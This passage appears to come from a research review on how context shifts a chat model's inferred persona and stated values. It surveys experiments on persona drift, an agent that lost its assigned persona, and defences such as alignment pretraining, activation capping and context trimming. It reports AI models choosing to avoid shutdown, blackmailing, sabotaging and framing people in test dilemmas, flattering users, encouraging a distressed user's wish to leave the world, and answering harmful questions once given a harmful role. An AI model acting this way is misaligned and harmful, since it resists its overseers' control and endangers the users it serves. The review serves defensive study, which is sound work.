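When two copies of the same model talked, they started out much like every other pair and then moved into a region typical of that model. The regions stayed distinct when the researchers replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones. When different models talked, each usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. How easily a persona shifts depends a lot on the model. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way to the partner's region), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27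 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

After each turn, the models also rated their own position on the topic from 1 to 5. In neutral discussions between copies, these ratings levelled off at a value typical of the model rather than growing steadily more extreme. This counts against a simple echo-chamber theory and is roughly what we should expect from a Bayesian model that reads its own replies.

A Bayesian model should also settle on different personas in different runs of the same conversation. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the conversations three times and got similar endpoints, but three runs are too few to rule out rare personas. A persona that 10% of runs settle on would be missing from all three about 73% of the time.

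Ko and Geiping describe an earlier finding that is harder to explain. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". If the hidden concept were a fixed persona, a Bayesian model would have to give the blissful persona a probability of about 90% from the start, yet the conversations began quite normally.

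The model may infer a storyline with stages rather than a fixed character, as in the story view that Marks and colleagues describe. Alternatively, small biases may build up because each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it has just read, which a coherent Bayesian reader would not do.

### Return to the default persona

Assigned personas often fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and kept the conversations going for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes. In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked copies of the model the same set of questions, separately from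 the conversation itself.

As the conversations went on, the models became less like their characters, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a persona. They also refused more harmful requests, whereas the Waluigi argument implies that they should have behaved worse. The longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context, so the instructions were still in context.

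Accumulating evidence can explain part of this. A request for a recipe is more probable in a chat with an assistant than in one with a vampire, and personas did fade faster in conversations full of such requests. But they also faded in the interviews, where each question prompted the model to stay in character and each in-character reply added to the evidence for the persona. The models gave the most probable reply each time, which should have entrenched the leading persona further. So explaining the interviews seems to require some forgetting, or a pull towards the default persona that doesn't come from the text. One plausible mechanism, from earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, is that a model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows.

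Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, measured the return in more detail, but for styles rather than characters. They wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Three models answered every script three times: normally, with instructions to be sarcastic, and with instructions to be cold and machine-like. A judge model scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as inappropriateness and empathy. The table shows how far the replies in each style were from the same model's normal ones.

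| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, but Gemini kept nearly all of it, so any general law of forgetting would have to account for that difference.

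The styles might have faded for at least two other reasons. In long conversations, a sliding window dropped old turns from the context, including some of the models' own sarcastic replies. The scripts were also fixed in advance, so the user never reacted to an insult. Someone who calmly asks the next question after being mocked behaves as if the assistant had been polite, and 100 such messages are a fair amount of evidence for a polite assistant.

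The model's default behavior may also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* suggests that a model with no assigned persona can drift when the conversation is emotional. Reani and colleagues compared each reply with the model's normal reply at the same point in the same script, so a cold model that grows warmer may be approaching a default that has changed since the first turn.

Personas don't always fade. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated stories. When they had an explicit description of their character, they stayed close to it throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 and a median slope of zero. Without the description, a model had to infer the character from the story so far, and it matched the intended character less closely as the transcript grew. An inferred persona may therefore not last as long as an assigned one. But the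 model might instead have inferred a somewhat different character as the story developed, rather than returning to its default.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose a general pull that keeps drift within limits. They measured how far the predictions of small open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for keeping to the task. For each turn, they compared the divergence $D$ with its change by the next turn:

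$$\Delta D = a + bD$$

If $b$ is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the drift should settle at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, or 17.6 with reminders of the goal. A stable level fits the forgetting equation, which also has one. But a negative $b$ is weak evidence of a restoring force, because purely random variation around a fixed level would also make $b$ negative. In addition, the tasks concerned goals and formatting, not values.

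### An agent that stopped being Paul

The clearest reversal experiment, described in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), began with an accident. A personal agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, ran continuously and received automated "heartbeat" messages that told it to check for tasks. It began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the persona instructions only with the first message of a session, so later turns included the conversation history but not the instructions.

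Fraile Navarro then deliberately recreated the fault. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona instructions came with every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when they came only with the first. Restoring the instructions brought back the Paul persona in 10 out of 10 sessions, and in 5 out of 5 conversations that had already lost it.

This pattern fits a simple accumulation of evidence, in which the instructions are one large piece that the software can remove and put back. Without the instructions, the outcome depended on the rest of the context. The persona survived in all 20 sessions after a rich conversation between Paul and a human, but failed in all 10 after a single heartbeat exchange.

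More heartbeats made no clear difference. The failure rate was 10 out of 10 after one, three and fifteen heartbeats, and 7 out of 10 after seven. Since every session failed after just one heartbeat, these results can't show whether more would have added to the effect. The sessions that kept their instructions are more useful, because up to fifteen heartbeats did not weaken Paul, as simple accumulation predicts for neutral text.

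In the original incident, the agent went back to normal after the user objected that they were talking to Paul at that moment. The same objection restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking. Only 1 answered as Paul. The other 17 answered as Claude, even though their conversation looked normal. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions answered as Paul.

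The same could happen with values. A model that has stopped talking like the grandfather might still hold his view of promises, and only questions about promises and related values would reveal it.

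## What could make stated values harder to shift

If persona inference is right, a chat model's values shift when text in its context outweighs the prior on the default persona. A version of the log-odds formula shows where a developer could intervene:

$$\ell = b + \sum_t w_t\, e_t$$

Here $\ell$ is the log odds of some other persona, $b$ is its prior log odds, $e_t$ is the evidence in item $t$ of the context, and $w_t$ is the weight the model gives that item. Developers can lower $b$ through training, teach the model to use smaller weights, remove items from the context, or restrict the activations that represent the persona. Most tests of these defences measure harmful behaviour rather than stated values, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the defences would keep stated values from shifting.

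### Training on descriptions of well-behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many AI characters, including quite a few villains. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 once gave itself the secret goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that post-training taught it this goal, and they recommend adding better AI role models to the training text.

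Training on descriptions alone can change how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of this.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

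Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered an AI assistant two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful for many possible goals. Tice and colleagues had written documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, but not for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
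|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The advantage remained after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Training on the documents lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

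After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the idea that the documents only change a prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned a lot about it. Something similar might explain why filtering helped less than adding good examples, many of which show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

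Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, likewise found it hard to remove behaviour by filtering the replies used for fine-tuning. For small sets of prompts, replacing the original replies with replies from another model stopped the trained model from resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, but dropping those prompts did not.

Tice and colleagues measured their models' default persona but not how much text it takes to shift it. The added documents also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, so a better default persona isn't necessarily a more stable one. The amount of text needed to reach the transition point grows slowly as the prior falls, so even a large change in the prior may provide only modest protection.

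### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They think Claude 4 models treated these scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. A different name gives the model no reason to sabotage research, so this looks a lot like persona inference.

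They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that explain the model's values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
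| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It also produced the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

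Kutasov and colleagues also trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

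Even so, the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't fully attach to the Claude persona, which would let context bring out another one.

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found this problem when they trained on near-copies of their test. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, with experience of newer models, so the success of the advice data may be an exception.

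Some evidence suggests, however, that training fixes can generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each fix targeted a failure that researchers could already measure, and making a whole character hold up in unforeseen conversations is harder.

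### Giving text less weight as evidence about the speaker

Developers train chat models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's. They also train the models to treat quoted documents and tool results as information, so that they don't follow orders inside a web page. Fraile Navarro cites work by Wallace and colleagues on such training, along with a later finding that the hierarchy is unreliable for some kinds of conflict.

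This training governs whose instructions the model obeys, but values can shift without an instruction. The story about the grandfather's shop contains none, and a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly could still treat the story as evidence about which persona is answering.

To keep its stated values from shifting, the model would have to give the story less weight as evidence about the speaker. In the running example, two passages add 6.00 to the log odds and raise the probability of the grandfather persona from 1% to 80%. If user text counted for only a quarter as much, the passages would add 1.50 and raise the probability to 4%. A developer could train for this by asking the same value question after many stories, quotations and self-descriptions, and rewarding the model for giving the same answer it gives without them.

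Such training could easily go too far. In the sycophancy experiments, less sycophantic models were also less willing to follow reliable sources. Ideally, a model would learn facts from the user's text without inferring a new speaker from it, but those experiments suggest the two may be hard to separate.

Giving system instructions more weight has a different drawback. It protects the persona that the system prompt describes, so the quality of the defence depends on who wrote the prompt.

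### Activation capping

A more direct approach is to change the activations while the model runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues introduce activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. At each token, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation is at 7, nothing changes. If the activation is at 3, the formula adds $2v$ and brings it back to 5. Ordinary steering would push the activation by the same amount in both cases.

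Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ using 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from models playing roles. The best setting was the 25th percentile of positions, about where the average default reply lies. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

They tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful role and a harmful question. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of these combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the question came without a role. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

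This is an impressive result for a change that needs no retraining, but a 60% cut to rates like those above still leaves at least a quarter of the replies harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same evaluations, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. They didn't test it on a frontier model or on one trained to reason.

They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen hedged where the original had encouraged the user's delusions. In another, the original Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

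For ordinary value shifts, the main limitation is that the axis measures distance from the default assistant. A consultant with strict views on promises, or a conservative assistant whose default counterpart is progressive, might lie well within the allowed range, so capping would let the model answer as either one. To protect a particular value, developers would probably also need a direction for that value, but steering towards one value can shift related ones unpredictably.

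### Changing what stays in the context

The simplest defence is to keep a description of the default persona in the context. The agent called Paul often lost its assigned persona when the software stopped sending the persona instructions. When the software sent them on every turn, Fraile Navarro found no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original incident. The software's developers have since made this the default.

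Paul's case is about restoring missing instructions, though, and it's less clear what repeating them adds when they are still in the context. An ideal reader would learn nothing from a second copy, so repetition should help only if the model gives less weight to older text. In the drift experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the goal reduced the drift by only about a seventh.

Describing the model's values in the system prompt can even backfire, as it often did when researchers gave models their own value rankings.

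Trimming old messages limits how much evidence can build up. Suppose the context holds only the last 20 of the weak sentences from earlier, each 1.2 times as probable if the grandfather is answering. Starting from a 1% prior, his probability can't rise above 28%, whereas with unlimited history it passes 50% at the 26th sentence. Trimming doesn't help against two strong passages that fit in a single message. It also discards things the user expects the model to remember, and careless trimming may remove the persona instructions too.

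A summary can preserve some of that information. In Shnaidman's tests with factual questions, replacing the conversation with a neutral summary usually undid the shift. The same approach could work for memory between conversations. A note that the user's grandfather owned a hardware shop is useful if the user later asks about shop fittings, and it carries less evidence about the speaker than the full story. But a note that the user admires people who never break a promise would carry more of the shift into the next conversation.

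### A theoretical limit

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, enough context can bring out any behaviour that keeps some probability. They write the distribution of text from a model with an empty context as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

where $P_{-}$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_{+}$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the ill-behaved one. A score from −1 to +1 rates how well each sentence behaves, and the average score of $P_{-}$ is negative.

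The crucial assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable. However much text from $P_{-}$ has come before, the next sentence from it must add more than some fixed amount $\beta$, on average, to the log odds of $P_{-}$. After $n$ such sentences, the expected log odds are therefore at least roughly

$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + n\beta$$

This grows without limit, so for any $\alpha$ above zero, some context makes the model behave almost exactly like $P_{-}$. Lowering $\alpha$ only makes the required context longer. With some further assumptions, the same holds when a protective system prompt comes first, since the prompt adds only a finite amount of evidence for $P_{+}$.

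Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary signs, in Llama models, that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable. Such training could lower $\alpha$ while raising $\beta$, making the behaviour rarer at the start but giving each sentence of evidence for it more effect.

The mixture itself assumes very little, so the result depends on $\alpha$ being above zero and on $\beta$ holding at every length. If the total evidence that context can provide about the speaker has a ceiling $C$, the log odds can never exceed

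$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + C$$

With a prior of 1% and a ceiling of 3.00, the ill-behaved component never exceeds 17%, however long the context. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to this model.

Forgetting puts a ceiling on how much persona evidence can accumulate, as does a strong enough discount for overlapping evidence. Activation capping would also do this if the log odds depend linearly on the position along the axis. However, the curve that best described persona evidence in Llama had no ceiling, so current models may not have one by default. Context windows are finite, but at up to a million tokens they are too long to provide much protection.

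A ceiling on how far context can shift a model would make it worse at predicting text. After a hundred pages by an extremist, a good predictor should predict that the next page will be extremist too. That matters for a pretrained model, but developers don't need the assistant's own replies to continue the views in its context.

The theorem also implies little about ordinary use, because it shows only that some text would produce the behaviour. A person who just wants advice about a promise may never write anything like that text.

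### Which shifts a model should resist

A model that never changed its answers to value questions would be a poor adviser. Suppose a user who is deciding whether to keep a promise mentions that other people have already made plans that depend on it. That is a good reason to keep the promise, and it might raise the default persona's rate of insisting on it from 20% to 45%. A story about a grandfather could produce the same 45% without giving any reason to keep the promise, by raising the probability of the grandfather persona from 1% to 36%.

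The good reason and the story would lead to identical answers to the question about promises, but different answers to other questions. In the earlier example, the default persona lends money without a contract 30% of the time and the grandfather 65%. After the good reason, the rate should stay at 30%, because other people's plans have nothing to do with lending. After the story, it rises to 43%, although nobody has mentioned loans.

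Researchers can test whether the reasons given in a conversation are enough to change a model's answer by giving only those reasons to a fresh copy of the model and asking the question again. If the copy gives the new answer, the reasons were enough to produce it. Otherwise, something else in the conversation was responsible, perhaps an inferred persona or a tendency to please the user.

A shift can pass this check and still be unjustified, because the reasons for it may be bad. GPT-5 changed sides on most questions when another model argued with it for ten rounds. Some of those arguments may have been good, but a model that changes sides so easily probably gives too much weight to whoever spoke last.

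*The Assistant Axis* draws a similar distinction when discussing a conversation with Qwen about AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues object that Qwen's change of view seemed to come from flattering the user rather than from thinking about the question. They don't want the model to deny outright that an AI could have experiences. A model should be able to change its mind on that subject if someone gives it a better argument.

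Some changes of persona are also what the user wants. A novelist who asks for a grandfather's dialogue may need him to sound certain that promises are sacred, and a student may want to practise arguing against a convincing opponent. These shifts are fine because the user knows who is speaking. They become a problem when someone asks for the assistant's own view and unknowingly gets a character's.

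It may be possible to allow roles and still protect values. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen in the conversation where it played a broker of inside information, it still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is one conversation, and a cap tight enough to stop every unwanted shift might also make fictional villains unconvincing.

Training can fix a value too firmly. After one-sided training on everyday dilemmas, Llama 3.1 could rarely follow instructions to answer from both sides. Such a model couldn't explain the other side to someone trying to understand it.

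Making values harder to shift also makes mistakes harder to correct. If developers have given the default persona a poor view on some question, a user's good argument may be the first sign of the problem, and a model that ignores it will repeat the same bad advice in every conversation. Tice and colleagues point out that people with bad aims could use these training methods too.
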